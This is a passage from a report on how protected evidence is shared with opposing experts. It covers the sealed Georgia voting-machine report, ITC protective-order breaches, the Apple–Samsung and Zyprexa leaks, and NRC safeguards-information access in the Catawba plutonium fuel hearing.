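| December 2021 | The judge tells the parties to share the report with Dominion | Dominion |
| February 2022 | The judge lets the two researchers send it to CISA, the federal agency responsible for election infrastructure | CISA |
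| June 3, 2022 | CISA confirms the flaws and publishes an advisory listing nine of them | The public, but with few details |
| June 14, 2023 | The court releases the report | The public, apart from a few technical details |

The manufacturer, the only company that could rewrite the software, therefore waited five months to see the report. Officials in the 16 other states that used the machine in some areas waited eleven months for an official warning. During this period, The Daily Beast reported that election officials in Ohio and Louisiana wanted to learn more about the alleged flaws. Voters and independent experts waited almost two years for the report itself.

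County officials did know that something was wrong. Huseman, a journalist at the election news site Votebeat, wrote that Halderman had published a general summary in August 2021 and that one of the plaintiffs had emailed it to every county in Georgia. But the summary was too general for officials to tell which precautions to take. Publishing only a summary also left Halderman open to attacks he could not answer in public. The Georgia Secretary of State's office dismissed his work as the assertions of someone paid to help a lawsuit by "liberal activists", and challenged him to ask the judge to release the report. Halderman was an opposing expert, so readers had good reason to want a second opinion. CISA's advisory provided one, but only after the report had been sealed for most of a year.

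The state later asked for the report's release too. Judge Amy Totenberg disliked how people were using it politically, but she refused to release it until she had seen the parties' proposed redactions. Her caution is understandable, since a full description of the attack could have helped someone carry it out. But the secrecy was less useful than it seemed, because in early 2021, before Halderman filed the report, election insiders in at least one Georgia county had given unauthorized people repeated access to the equipment. Those people copied the software and distributed it widely. Anyone with a copy could look for the same flaws, while election officials elsewhere had not yet received a warning.

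In March 2022, Dominion responded to the report by hiring MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government, which concluded that the attacks were "operationally infeasible". Halderman objected that MITRE had tested neither the machines nor the software, and had assumed that the state strictly controlled access to both. The plaintiffs also complained that Dominion had given MITRE the unredacted report to rebut while the public could read neither document. The court released both documents on the same day. Starks (2023) observed in *Court unseals long-awaited election security reports* that the two sides could not agree on what to conclude from them.

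Besides the federal warning, the review led Dominion to produce new software, which federal officials certified in March 2023. Halderman could not check whether it fixed the flaws because he did not have access to it. Georgia announced that it would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election, so it voted that year on machines with known flaws. Totenberg had publicly expressed concern about the system, but Votebeat noted in 2022 that she had not forced the state to make any major change it was not already prepared to make. In 2025 she ruled against the plaintiffs because they lacked standing, meaning the kind of personal injury that would entitle them to sue.

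### How often do the secrets leak?

None of the reviewers in these three cases appears to have leaked the material they examined, but three prominent cases can't show how often leaks happen. Better evidence comes from the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that decides whether imports have injured American industries and whether imported products infringe patents. Companies give it prices, customer lists and technical secrets, and it lets their opponents' lawyers and experts see this information under *administrative protective orders*, the agency's version of a court's protective order.

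The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024) is the latest in a series of breach notices going back to 1991. It and the 2021, 2022 and 2023 editions cover five fiscal years. The Commission found a breach in every investigation it completed in that time, but it opens an investigation only when it has reason to believe that someone has broken an order.

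| Fiscal year | Investigations, all finding a breach | Private reprimands | Warning letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 10 | 12 | 35 |
| 2023 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| 2024 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 34 | 47 |

Nearly all of these breaches were accidents. In at least 15 of the 25 investigations, someone had put secret information into a public filing, often by missing a footnote or attaching the wrong document. In one case from the 2022 edition, 18 lawyers at the same firm could have caught a secret in a footnote, but all of them missed it. In another, a paralegal hid secret passages by turning the text white, but readers could recover the words from the file. Other leaks came through a client's bill, a shared link and a lawyer's remarks in open court.

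The case closest to a deliberate breach appears in the 2023 edition. Lawyers used a confidential exhibit in a second lawsuit while still negotiating permission to do so. When the other side refused, the lawyers tried to remove the exhibit, but their staff filed it publicly by mistake. The Commission accepted that the publication was accidental but did not excuse the lawyers' earlier use of the exhibit.

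Lawyers and their staff caused most of these breaches, although holders worry a great deal about opposing experts. The Commission found an outside expert or consultant in breach in only two of the 25 investigations. One expert had copied a sentence from a confidential ruling into six reports for another court. The Commission reported in 2024 that the other, an economic consultant, had shown a slide containing secret prices at two meetings and then on a large screen at a public hearing. But lawyers write and file most of the documents, so these figures do not show that an individual expert is less likely to leak than an individual lawyer.

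The Commission can impose severe penalties. In import-injury cases it can ban a person, along with the person's partners and employer, from practicing before it for up to seven years, and it can refer the matter to a federal prosecutor. In these five years its harshest sanction was a private reprimand, and it does not count a warning letter as a sanction. It normally keeps the names of those involved secret. A holder might reasonably doubt that such mild, private sanctions deter anyone. But the Commission treats prompt reporting as a reason for leniency, and lawyers might be slower to admit a missed footnote if they expected it to end their careers.

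These figures can't be turned into a leak rate because the notices don't state how many people were admitted. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Revisions to Administrative Protective Order Forms and Applications* gives an average of about 344 applications a year, but that figure counts applications rather than people and covers only import-injury and related cases, while many of the breaches occurred in patent cases.

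Even a proper rate would be a lower bound, because the Commission can count only the leaks that somebody notices and reports. In at least 14 of the 25 investigations, someone outside the responsible firm noticed the problem first, usually an opposing lawyer reading a public filing. No opposing lawyer would see a file that stayed on the wrong person's computer. Some breaches came to light very late:

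- One firm left 79 exhibits containing secrets on the public record for about 15 months, until it learned that opposing lawyers in an unrelated lawsuit had opened them.
- A client could open restricted files for a day, and the responsible lawyer found out about 14 months later.
- Another firm assured the Commission that it had destroyed a set of documents, then found more of them in a misnamed folder about five years later.

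When an expert uses remembered information in later work, there may be no document to find. The totals also leave out some known breaches. In patent cases, the Commission's count excludes breaches that occur and are discovered while the case is before an administrative law judge, who deals with them.

### A missed redaction in Apple v. Samsung

A missed redaction can expose the secrets of a company that isn't part of the lawsuit. In March 2012, during the patent fight between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, prepared a draft report by David Teece, one of Samsung's experts, to share with its client. The draft included the confidential terms on which Apple licensed patents from Nokia and other companies. Only outside lawyers and approved experts were allowed to see those terms. Quinn Emanuel blacked out parts of the report but missed some of the terms, then put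 it on a server that Samsung's staff could use. Dozens of them gained access to it.

The leak became a public dispute only in 2013, after Nokia and Samsung met to discuss their own patent license. According to Nokia, a Samsung executive said at the meeting that he knew the terms of Apple's deal. Knowing them would have helped Samsung, since a buyer who knows what a rival pays can refuse to pay more. If the executive hadn't mentioned it, Nokia might never have found out.

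Apple and Nokia asked for sanctions. In January 2014, Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal found that Quinn Emanuel had broken the protective order, but he did not find enough evidence that Samsung had deliberately misused the terms. He ordered the firm to reimburse Apple and Nokia for the more than $2 million they had spent pursuing the matter, but Samsung's negotiators would still know any figures they had read.

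### The Zyprexa documents

In 2006, an opposing expert deliberately leaked documents covered by a protective order. Patients were suing the drug company Eli Lilly over Zyprexa, an antipsychotic they said had caused weight gain and diabetes, and Lilly had handed over millions of pages under the order. The expert, David Egilman, was a physician hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers. He thought some of the documents showed Lilly playing down the risks.

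Under the order, anyone who received a subpoena from another court that demanded the documents had to tell Lilly and give it a reasonable chance to object. Alex Berenson, a reporter at *The New York Times*, put Egilman in contact with James Gottstein, an Alaskan lawyer who campaigned against forced psychiatric treatment. In early December, Gottstein used an unrelated case in Alaska to send Egilman a subpoena with a deadline two weeks away. Egilman notified Lilly. Gottstein then sent an amended subpoena with an earlier deadline, and Egilman began sending him the documents without telling Lilly about the change. By the time Lilly's lawyers understood what was happening, Gottstein had passed copies on. The *Times* began publishing front-page articles about the documents on December 17.

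Gottstein argued that he had followed the protective order's procedure, and that patients and doctors needed to know about a danger to health. Judge Jack Weinstein, who was overseeing the lawsuits, rejected this in February 2007. He found that the three men had schemed to get around the order, and that anyone who thought the public needed the documents could have asked him to lift their protection. He ordered Gottstein and several others to return their copies and not to spread them further. He did not order the *Times* to stop reporting, and he declined to pursue websites that had posted the documents, because copies were already beyond the court's control. An appeals court upheld the order against Gottstein in 2010. Egilman settled with Lilly for $100,000 and admitted that he had broken the protective order.

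Lilly complained that the selected documents gave a misleading picture. But later events suggest that the public had an interest in at least some of them. In October 2007 Lilly strengthened Zyprexa's warnings about weight gain and high blood sugar, though it is unclear whether the leak contributed. In 2008 Weinstein himself unsealed many of the company's documents. The following year Lilly pleaded guilty to promoting Zyprexa for unapproved uses and agreed to pay about $1.4 billion.

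### When an expert finds a danger to the public

Good reasons support Weinstein's answer that a person who finds a danger should go to the judge. An expert sees only part of a holder's records, may misread them, and works for one side. If experts could release whatever they thought important, holders would fight every request for access, and judges would have less reason to grant it. Egilman's leak probably made it easier for holders to argue against opposing experts in later cases.

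But going to the judge can take a long time, and the people at risk may not know they have anything to ask for. The other defendants in the FST cases depended on journalists to bring a motion. In *Curling*, the plaintiffs, the state, Dominion and CISA had all asked for the report's release by the time the court agreed. The challenger's lawyers may not ask for release either, because their duty is to their own client. If the holder offers that client a generous settlement on condition that the evidence stays secret, the lawyers may have to accept it, even if they think other people are in danger.

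Some lawmakers have tried to limit this kind of secrecy. Since 1990, Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act has barred the state's courts from issuing orders that conceal a "public hazard". Such a rule suits a case like Zyprexa, where patients could protect themselves once they knew about the risk and nobody could use the information to hurt them. It is a poor fit for *Curling*, because the details that would help an election official repair a machine could also help an attacker break into it.

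The *Curling* court released the findings in stages, first to the manufacturer, then to a federal agency, and then to the public, in outline and later almost in full. Security researchers who are not bound by a protective order often disclose in similar stages, but many give the manufacturer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. When Totenberg authorized the tests in 2020, she could have set such a timetable and named a government agency to receive any dangerous finding at once, which would have shortened the wait for Dominion and for other states. It would still have been hard to decide when to publish the details, because Georgia had not installed the update when the report came out. If judges always waited until every affected machine had been repaired, a holder could keep the details secret by delaying the repair.

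## How does the US nuclear regulator let intervenors see safeguards information?

People who live near a nuclear plant can contest its license before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian nuclear power. Some of the evidence describes how guards protect the plant, and it could help an attacker as much as the details of Halderman's attack on Georgia's voting machines. The NRC therefore makes readers sign a promise of secrecy, but only after its staff have checked each person's background and decided whether that person needs the evidence.

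An *intervenor* is a person or group that the NRC admits as a party to contest an application. To be admitted, a challenger must show standing, meaning that the license could harm its interests, and must put forward at least one admissible *contention*, a specific objection backed by facts or expert opinion. A licensing board, whose judges have legal and technical expertise, normally rules on both. A challenger may therefore need secret documents to write the contention that would make it a party, whereas the people suing Toyota were already parties when they demanded the code.

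### Three grades of protected material

| Grade | Typical contents | Main legal basis | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUNSI (sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information) | Trade secrets, personal records, less detailed security information | NRC policy and section 2.390 of its rules | A legitimate need |
| Safeguards information | Detailed security measures, locations of vital equipment | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act and sections 73.21 to 73.23 of the NRC's rules | Clearance and need to know |
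| Classified information | Some uranium enrichment technology, national security secrets | The Atomic Energy Act and presidential orders | A higher clearance and need to know |

*Clearance* is an official finding, after a background check, that a person can be trusted with protected information. *Need to know* is a separate finding that the person needs a particular document for a particular task.

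SUNSI is an administrative label with no statute of its own. Section 2.390 lets the NRC withhold such material from the public on much the same grounds as those in the Freedom of Information Act. An applicant that wants a document withheld as commercially confidential must file an affidavit giving its reasons.

Congress created the middle grade in 1980, when it added section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section covers details such as the security measures for nuclear material, if disclosing them could significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage. It also requires the NRC to use the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public. Anyone who breaks the rules can face civil and criminal penalties, whether or not they work in the nuclear industry. In the NRC's regulations, section 73.21 sets out the general duty to protect safeguards information, section 73.22 gives detailed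 handling rules, and section 73.23 sets lighter rules for some less sensitive sites and materials.

The NRC has separate procedures for classified material in hearings, set out in subpart I of part 2 of its rules. They require a full security clearance and encourage the parties to use unclassified evidence wherever they can.

### Two disputes at Diablo Canyon

The NRC worked out how to share security plans during a long dispute over Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, opposed the plant's operating license and wanted to examine its security plan. In 1977 an NRC appeal board ruled that intervenors could see the relevant parts of such a plan under a protective order if they had an expert competent to evaluate it. The NRC's commissioners confirmed in 1980 that intervenors may contest a plant's security and that the agency's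 rules allow them to receive sensitive information under suitable protective orders. The group won access, but the appeal board heard the dispute in private and found the plan adequate in 1981.

The limits of this approach became clear 30 years later, when the same group, Mothers for Peace, contested a storage site for used fuel at Diablo Canyon. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the NRC could not simply refuse to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there. NRC staff studied the question and concluded that the effects would not be significant, but they withheld some of the information behind that conclusion. Mothers for Peace asked for a closed hearing to examine the withheld material, and the Commission refused.

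In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Commission did not have to hold a closed hearing. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1981, in a case about nuclear weapons storage in Hawaii, that environmental law does not force an agency to publish what it may keep secret under freedom of information law. A closed hearing would not have published anything, so Mothers for Peace had a reasonable argument that secrecy and a fair challenge were compatible. But after the 2011 ruling, a challenger cannot count on the courts to order a closed hearing on an environmental finding, and whether it gets one depends largely on the Commission's own rules and choices.

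### How to ask for access

By then the Commission had changed its procedures so that people could request protected material before becoming parties. Since 2008 it has attached a standard access order to hearing notices where it thinks challengers may need such material. The order in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Framatome, Inc.; Framatome Fuel Fabrication Facility; License Amendment Application* (2025) is typical. Framatome had applied to make a new kind of fuel, made of coated uranium particles, at its plant in Richland, Washington. The NRC withheld from the public 23 of the 28 application documents listed in the notice, including every listed chapter and drawing from the summary of the plant's safety analysis, which identifies possible accidents and the measures meant to prevent them. A notice about Urenco's enrichment plant in New Mexico, published in the Federal Register (2025)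 nine months earlier, included a nearly identical order.

Under the Framatome order, anyone who wants access must send the NRC a letter within ten days of the notice, describing the interest that the license change could harm. A person who wants SUNSI must also explain why the public versions of the documents are not enough to support a contention.

Requests for safeguards information must meet stricter requirements. The letter must name everyone who would read the material, including experts and assistants, and explain each person's need to know. The requester must also explain why a specific contention requires the information, and show that they or someone they have hired has the technical competence to use it. The NRC warns that broad requests are unlikely to succeed, and its staff may black out parts of a document that the requester does not need. An expert who already holds a clearance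 must still meet the need-to-know requirement.

A challenger must explain what is probably wrong with a security plan before reading it, which can be difficult. The NRC insists on this because, if a general wish to look for faults were enough, anyone living near a plant could ask for the whole plan, and the "need to know" requirement would mean very little. A good expert can sometimes identify likely faults from public rules and known weaknesses at similar plants, but a group without one will find this much harder.

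Each proposed reader of safeguards information must also:

- complete a federal background questionnaire online
- provide fingerprints for an FBI check of criminal records
- pay $310.

Some categories of people are exempt from the background check, though they must still show a need to know. Because the NRC returns incomplete packages without processing them, a residents' group has ten days to notice the announcement, find a suitable expert, and get the expert's forms and fingerprints in order, unless it has a good reason for a late request.

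### Who decides, and who can appeal

NRC staff have ten days from receiving a request to decide whether the requester is likely to establish standing and has a genuine need for the information. If so, they start preparing the documents. For safeguards information, the agency's Office of Administration must also decide whether each reader is "trustworthy and reliable".

A requester denied access for lack of standing or need has five days to ask a judge to reverse the decision. Before the Office of Administration makes a final decision to reject someone as untrustworthy, it must give that person the records it considered, so that they can correct or explain them. If it still rejects them, they can ask for a review. An appeal from either ruling goes to the Commission.

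The holder has less control here than under the model court order for patent cases, which lets it object to any opposing expert. Framatome could challenge a decision to release SUNSI, such as a trade secret, if the release would harm an interest of its own outside the hearing. The order gives it no such right for safeguards information. The government decides whom to trust with that information, which makes it harder for an applicant to keep out a capable critic. But the staff who review the application also make the first decision about who needs to see the evidence, and a challenger may believe those staff have missed something.

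### Reading and storing the documents

Before approved readers get the documents, a judge rules on the terms of a protective order, and each reader then has three days to sign a non-disclosure agreement or affidavit. Affidavits in NRC hearings have commonly also forbidden readers to use what they learn to confirm or deny information already circulating outside. Without such a term, a reader could reveal a secret by telling a journalist that a rumor was right.

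The storage rules for safeguards information resemble those for a source-code room. Readers must keep documents in a locked security container when nobody is using them, and destroy their copies thoroughly when they no longer need them. Any computer they use for the material must stay off networks that unauthorized people can reach, and they may not send it by ordinary email. The NRC may inspect a reader's security arrangements before it releases any documents. A small group that cannot afford a safe and a separate computer can instead read the material at an NRC-approved storage site, although its expert may have to travel there each time.

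### The Framatome timeline

The NRC published the Framatome notice on October 2, 2025. The notice set the dates for requests and petitions, and the other dates below come from counting the days in its target schedule.

| Day | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | October 14, 2025 | Requests for access (day 10 was a Sunday before a federal holiday) |
| 20 | October 22 | The staff's decision on standing and need |
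| 25 | October 27 | Challenges to that decision |
| 40 | November 11 | For SUNSI, the staff's proposed protective order |
| 60 | December 1 | Petitions to intervene, with every contention that does not depend on protected material |
| 190 | April 10, 2026 | For safeguards information, the end of background checks and the staff's proposed protective order |
| 205 | April 25 | Challenges to a finding that a reader is untrustworthy |

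Suppose a group asked for both SUNSI and safeguards information, the staff took all the time they were allowed, and a judge approved each protective order a week after the staff proposed it. The group would receive the SUNSI by November 21, and its contentions based on that material would be due on December 16. It would receive the safeguards information on April 20, more than six months after the notice, and have until May 15 to file contentions based on it. Framatome and the staff could answer until June 9, and the group could reply until June 16. The board would then decide whether to hear the group's objection.

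The group would have 25 days to study the security material and write its contentions. Barr's team spent more than a year on Toyota's code, though the comparison is imperfect because a contention does not have to prove the whole case. Even so, 25 days is short for a volunteer group whose expert may have to read everything in someone else's building.

The long wait also matters because the NRC does not always wait for a hearing to end before it decides. The law requires it to finish any hearing before it licenses a new power reactor, for example, but not before it grants most licenses for nuclear materials, the kind Framatome holds. The staff could therefore approve a change to such a license before an intervenor had seen the safeguards information. A board could still order changes afterwards, but the plant might already be running under the new terms.

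### New rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to speed up licensing. As a result, the NRC issued a rule on November 26, 2025 that immediately removed several of its procedural provisions, including part of section 2.390. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), the NRC explained that the provisions either conflicted with statutes or duplicated statutes and other binding rules. The rule did not open security plans to the public, because section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act and part 73 of the NRC's rules protect them separately.

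A second rule deals with the length of contested hearings. The president's order gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC argued in its March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), that its existing hearing schedules would usually far exceed those limits. It also thought judges had been too willing to extend deadlines for ordinary reasons, such as a complicated application or a lawyer's other cases.

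The rule is now final. The NRC published it on November 3, 2026, and it applies to hearing notices issued from December 3. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, who said that it "preserves public participation" while making hearings more efficient. Boards will no longer normally wait for the staff to finish their technical review before starting a hearing. Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an investment newsletter, sets out three tracks:

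| Track | Examples | Time to request a hearing | Target for completing the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days after the notice |
| Focused | Most license renewals and changes requested by a licensee | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Some small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

After receiving 33 sets of comments, the Commission dropped its plans to make challengers argue more of their case at the outset and prove standing in a separate, faster round. It also did not tighten the tests for standing or for contentions. Gayed reads these concessions as an attempt to weaken any later claim in court that the NRC had shut petitioners out.

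Neither account of the final rule mentions any change to who may see protected material. In March, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed ending its staff's duty to disclose documents in most licensing hearings, partly because challengers could already use its access orders to seek sensitive material. It also reasoned that most of the staff's other documents were online, and that applicants, who have a stake in the outcome, should be the ones to produce the evidence.

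But the new deadlines leave too little time for the old access schedule. A change like Framatome's would now normally go on the focused track, which has a target of 217 days for the whole hearing. In the example above, contentions based on safeguards information were due on day 225, eight days after that target. On the standard track, the last replies would arrive on day 257, leaving the board five days to admit the contention, hold a hearing and decide. On the expedited track, the target would pass before the staff's deadline for finishing the background check.

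These figures assume that every step takes as long as the schedule allows. The NRC could avoid most of the conflict by checking people faster, and it can write a shorter schedule into future access orders. Boards may also extend their deadlines in extraordinary circumstances. The March proposal cites an acceptable delay from after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when a board gave challengers to two nuclear plants more time because security information was unavailable. An intervenor could argue that a slow background check deserves the same treatment, since it can't control how quickly the government works. The NRC could answer that background checks are routine and that Congress and the president have both told it to hurry.

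## What did a cleared opposing expert achieve in a nuclear hearing?

In 2003 a citizens' group challenged a power company's plans for guarding weapons-grade plutonium at a nuclear plant in South Carolina. The group's lawyer and expert held clearances and read the company's secret plans. After a closed hearing, a licensing board imposed four extra conditions on the company, but the NRC's commissioners, who hear appeals from the boards, disapproved all four about three months later. The published rulings show how access to safeguards information works when the company, the regulator and the challenger disagree about nearly every document.

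### Plutonium at the Catawba plant

In February 2003 Duke Energy applied to test four assemblies of mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, at its Catawba plant near Charlotte. The plutonium came from surplus nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia planned to dispose of such plutonium by using it as fuel in power reactors. Time in the reactor would make the assemblies too radioactive to steal easily, but between delivery and loading Duke would be storing plutonium that a thief might turn into a bomb.

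Federal rules require especially strict security from anyone who holds a *formula quantity* of such material. For plutonium, the formula multiplies the weight by 2.5 and the threshold is 5 kilograms, so 2 kilograms is enough. Catawba would hold about 80 kilograms, 40 times that amount, according to *Anti-Plutonium Campaign Wins Concessions*, a report by the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, which opposed Duke.

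Only two other sites in the country had to meet these rules, and both processed highly enriched uranium. Duke argued that Catawba was different because it already had a strong guard force and the assemblies would make a poor target. Each was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than 6% plutonium. A thief would need a large quantity of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. In September 2003 Duke therefore asked for exemptions from some of the rules on worker clearances, searches, barriers and armed response.

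The League had petitioned for a hearing the month before. To write objections about security, it needed to see Duke's September submission, which was safeguards information. The League's lawyer, Diane Curran, and its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, already held clearances above the level required. Duke itself asked the board for a protective order, which the board issued on December 15. Curran and Lyman then read the submission. Nobody disputed that they could be trusted, so later arguments were about what they needed to know.

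### "Indispensable", not merely relevant

The League next asked for security orders that the NRC had issued to nuclear plants in 2003, in response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The orders included a revised *design basis threat*, the attack that a plant must be able to defeat. The published rules describe this attack in general terms, but the number of attackers and their weapons are secret. The League argued that it could not judge an exemption without knowing the standard that Duke's plans had to meet, and would have to base its objections on a "sheer guess". The staff replied that they would judge Duke's application only against the published regulations, not the orders. In January 2004 the board told the staff to show the League the orders that were safeguards information, but not the classified material.

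The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) reversed this on February 18 in decision CLI-04-06. It held that a challenger needs a document only if the document is "indispensable" to the task at hand, which at that stage was writing contentions. It was not enough for a document to be relevant or to provide background. The League could assume that Catawba met every general security requirement, and had only to ask whether Duke's extra measures for the plutonium were adequate.

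The commissioners reasoned that no later ruling could undo a wrongful disclosure. They also argued that accidental breaches become more likely as more people hold a secret, however careful and well vetted they are. The trade commission's record of missed footnotes and misfiled exhibits supports this second argument. But the commissioners' solution left Lyman to judge an addition to the plant's defenses without knowing the government's current estimate of the attack those defenses had to stop.

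The decision also included guidance that future boards should give "considerable deference" to the staff's view of what a challenger needs. If they overrule the staff, they should keep access as narrow as possible, for instance by releasing only parts of a document. This is a serious handicap for a challenger when the staff also support the application, as they did at Catawba. But some deference is reasonable, because the staff know the documents far better than a board that sees them for the first time.

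The next day, in the Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League's press release *Post-9/11 Terrorism Measures Not Applicable to Duke’s Plutonium Fuel* (2004), Curran accused the NRC of using secrecy to hide how little it had done since 2001. She could not prove this because she had not seen the orders, and the NRC would have had to publish them to disprove it.

The League had two weeks from the decision to file its security contentions. It filed five, and the board admitted one, Contention 5, which argued that Duke had not shown its exemptions to be lawful and safe. Another contention would have required Duke to defend against the tougher threat that the NRC had set, in orders issued after 2001, for the two uranium plants. The board referred that one to the commissioners. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of July 7 rejected it because the orders applied only to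 those two plants.

### Was Lyman expert enough?

In June 2004 the League requested more documents to prepare for the hearing. The staff refused on the new ground that the League had no need to know what was in them, because they found too little evidence that Lyman was an expert on security. They had not raised this objection when he read Duke's submission six months earlier.

The board called a closed session on June 25, at which the judges, Duke and the staff questioned Lyman about his background. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of July 2, Lyman had a doctorate in physics and had spent three years at Princeton studying the security of nuclear materials, including MOX fuel. He had also briefed the Central Intelligence Agency on the security of spent fuel. He acknowledged that he had little experience of the detailed tactics that guards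 use.

The judges decided that he was an expert anyway, because he understood how training, detection, barriers and communications work together in a plant's defenses and could ask probing questions about them. They said they had given the staff's view considerable deference, as CLI-04-06 required, but that the staff had paid too little attention to his record. The staff appealed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which put the ruling on hold during the appeal and then upheld it in CLI-04-21.

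The staff's concern was legitimate, since letting someone read a guard plan they cannot interpret adds risk without helping the judges. But people with tactical experience of defending nuclear plants presumably gained most of it working for plant owners or the government. If boards required such experience, challengers would have very few people to hire. The model court order for patent cases creates a similar shortage by excluding anyone who has worked for a competitor.

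### Documents that Duke might use at the hearing

A dispute in August concerned two short Duke documents that described how the guards would respond to an intrusion, including where they would go and how long they would take. This time Duke made the first decision about need to know, because it held the documents, and it refused access. It argued that it had not written or changed these procedures for the MOX fuel. It also argued that a document was indispensable only if a security expert could not analyze the extra measures without it.

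The staff disagreed with Duke. They thought the standard became easier to meet once a board had admitted a contention and the parties were gathering evidence. A document was then indispensable if it was reasonably likely to lead to evidence a party could use at the hearing, which is the ordinary test in a lawsuit.

Lyman told the judges that unless he knew how much time thieves would have before the guards arrived, he could not work out how they might take the fuel. Duke's lawyer admitted that the company might rely on the same documents to rebut such a scenario. The judges then ruled for the League, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of August 13 confirmed the ruling. They reasoned that if Duke produced the documents only when it needed them, the hearing would have to stop while Lyman studied them and revised his scenarios.

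The same reasoning helped the League in September, when the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that the League needed to see a revision of Catawba's security plan, partly because Duke had said it would rely on everything available to answer the League's scenarios. The board upheld that finding. A holder that wants to keep a document from its challenger may therefore have to give up using it in its own case, which seems fair.

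Another dispute shows why it helps to have a judge read the secret material. The League wanted an NRC guidance document on defending against the revised threat. The staff said the League didn't need it because the part of interest was already in Catawba's security plan, which the League had. Curran and Lyman could not check this without seeing the guidance. The judges compared the two documents and could not find the matching passages. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) of November 5 required the staff either to give the League a redacted copy or to mark the parallel passages for the board.

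All this took a lot of work. The board's final decision lists 20 of its own orders on access and related disputes, and six decisions by the commissioners. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission hearing transcript shows the judges checking the wording of a spoken ruling with their security adviser before announcing it. A group without a lawyer as experienced as Curran might well have given up.

### The complaint that the Commission had prejudged the case

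The most serious argument was over two classified documents containing security guidance that the NRC had issued in 2000 for plants holding large amounts of weapons-usable material. In September 2004 the board ruled that the League could see them, but on October 7 the commissioners reversed the board in CLI-04-29. They said the guidance did not apply to Catawba, whose plutonium was "not nearly as attractive" to thieves as the uranium at the other two plants, and that there was "no rational reason" for Catawba's level of security to change significantly.

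The League asked the commissioners to reconsider. The hearing was supposed to determine how much extra security the plutonium required, and the League complained that the commissioners had decided this before hearing the evidence. They had also used that conclusion to deny the League documents that might have helped it argue the opposite.

On December 8 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) rejected the complaint. The commissioners said that they sometimes have to consider matters close to the central issues of a case to decide whether a party needs a document. They pointed out that the League's quotation omitted a footnote, which let the board decide whether Duke's measures were adequate. Nobody disputed the assemblies' size, weight or low concentration of plutonium, and everyone, including Duke, agreed that Catawba needed some extra protection. The commissioners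 added that they would review the board's eventual decision "with an open mind".

The commissioners were right that nobody can judge whether someone needs a document without forming some view of the case. But they could have refused the documents on the ground alone that the guidance was written for a different kind of plant. Their remark about Catawba's level of security went further than the dispute required, and they would later have the power to overturn the board's decision on that subject. The NRC could reduce this problem by assigning disputes about access to someone who will not hear the appeal.

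### The closed hearing

The hearing, which was closed to the public, ran from January 11 to 14, 2005, and produced a transcript of more than 1,500 pages. Five witnesses submitted testimony for Duke and six for the staff. Lyman was the League's only witness. He presented possible attacks on the plant, mainly because Duke had asked the League to spell them out. The League also used sworn testimony given before the hearing by Howard Williams, who designed Catawba's defenses. The judges admitted the passages the League wanted, despite the staff's objection.

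The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Final Partial Initial Decision* (2005) went through Duke's requests one by one:

| Rule | Duke's argument | Argument against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearances for certain workers | Its own program already included FBI checks, random drug tests and regular reviews | The program did not specifically look for ties to terrorist groups | Exemption granted |
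| Armed guards and searches where the plutonium is kept | It already searched people when they entered the plant | A weakness involving armed guards, with the details blacked out | Granted with one condition |
| Three barriers around the plutonium, and a double barrier with alarms around the site | Its other measures gave equivalent protection | Duke had asked for part of this exemption only at the hearing | Granted |
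| A specially trained tactical response team | Its guards were equivalent in all but name | The guards had other duties, and Duke had not run some relevant exercises | Granted with three conditions |

Secret documents helped the League only when it could draw a specific objection from them, and it did best where Lyman could identify a particular gap in Duke's preparations. On the guards' training and fitness, he argued mainly that a greater threat called for better guards. The judges found he had offered little specific evidence and ruled for Duke.

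The judges were less persuaded by the claim that the fuel would not interest terrorists. They thought this depended on the group's skills, and one of the staff's own witnesses had testified that the ability to turn such fuel into a weapon depended on experience. The judges also admitted as evidence a speech by the former energy secretary Spencer Abraham about creating an elite force to guard nuclear material, but said they had given evidence of this kind little weight. The League therefore overstated the speech's effect when it later wrote that the speech had helped to defeat Duke's argument.

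The judges also had to interpret a published rule that requires plants to defend this kind of material against a small group able to operate as "two or more teams". Duke and the staff thought being able to stop two teams was enough, while the League thought a plant had to prepare for at least three. The judges decided that a plant must be ready for two teams and for more than two, because the attackers would choose how to divide up. They concluded that Duke had not shown it could do this.

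### Four conditions

The board issued its decision under seal on March 10, 2005. It released a redacted version on April 18, after consulting the parties and its security adviser. Duke could have its exemptions if it met four conditions:

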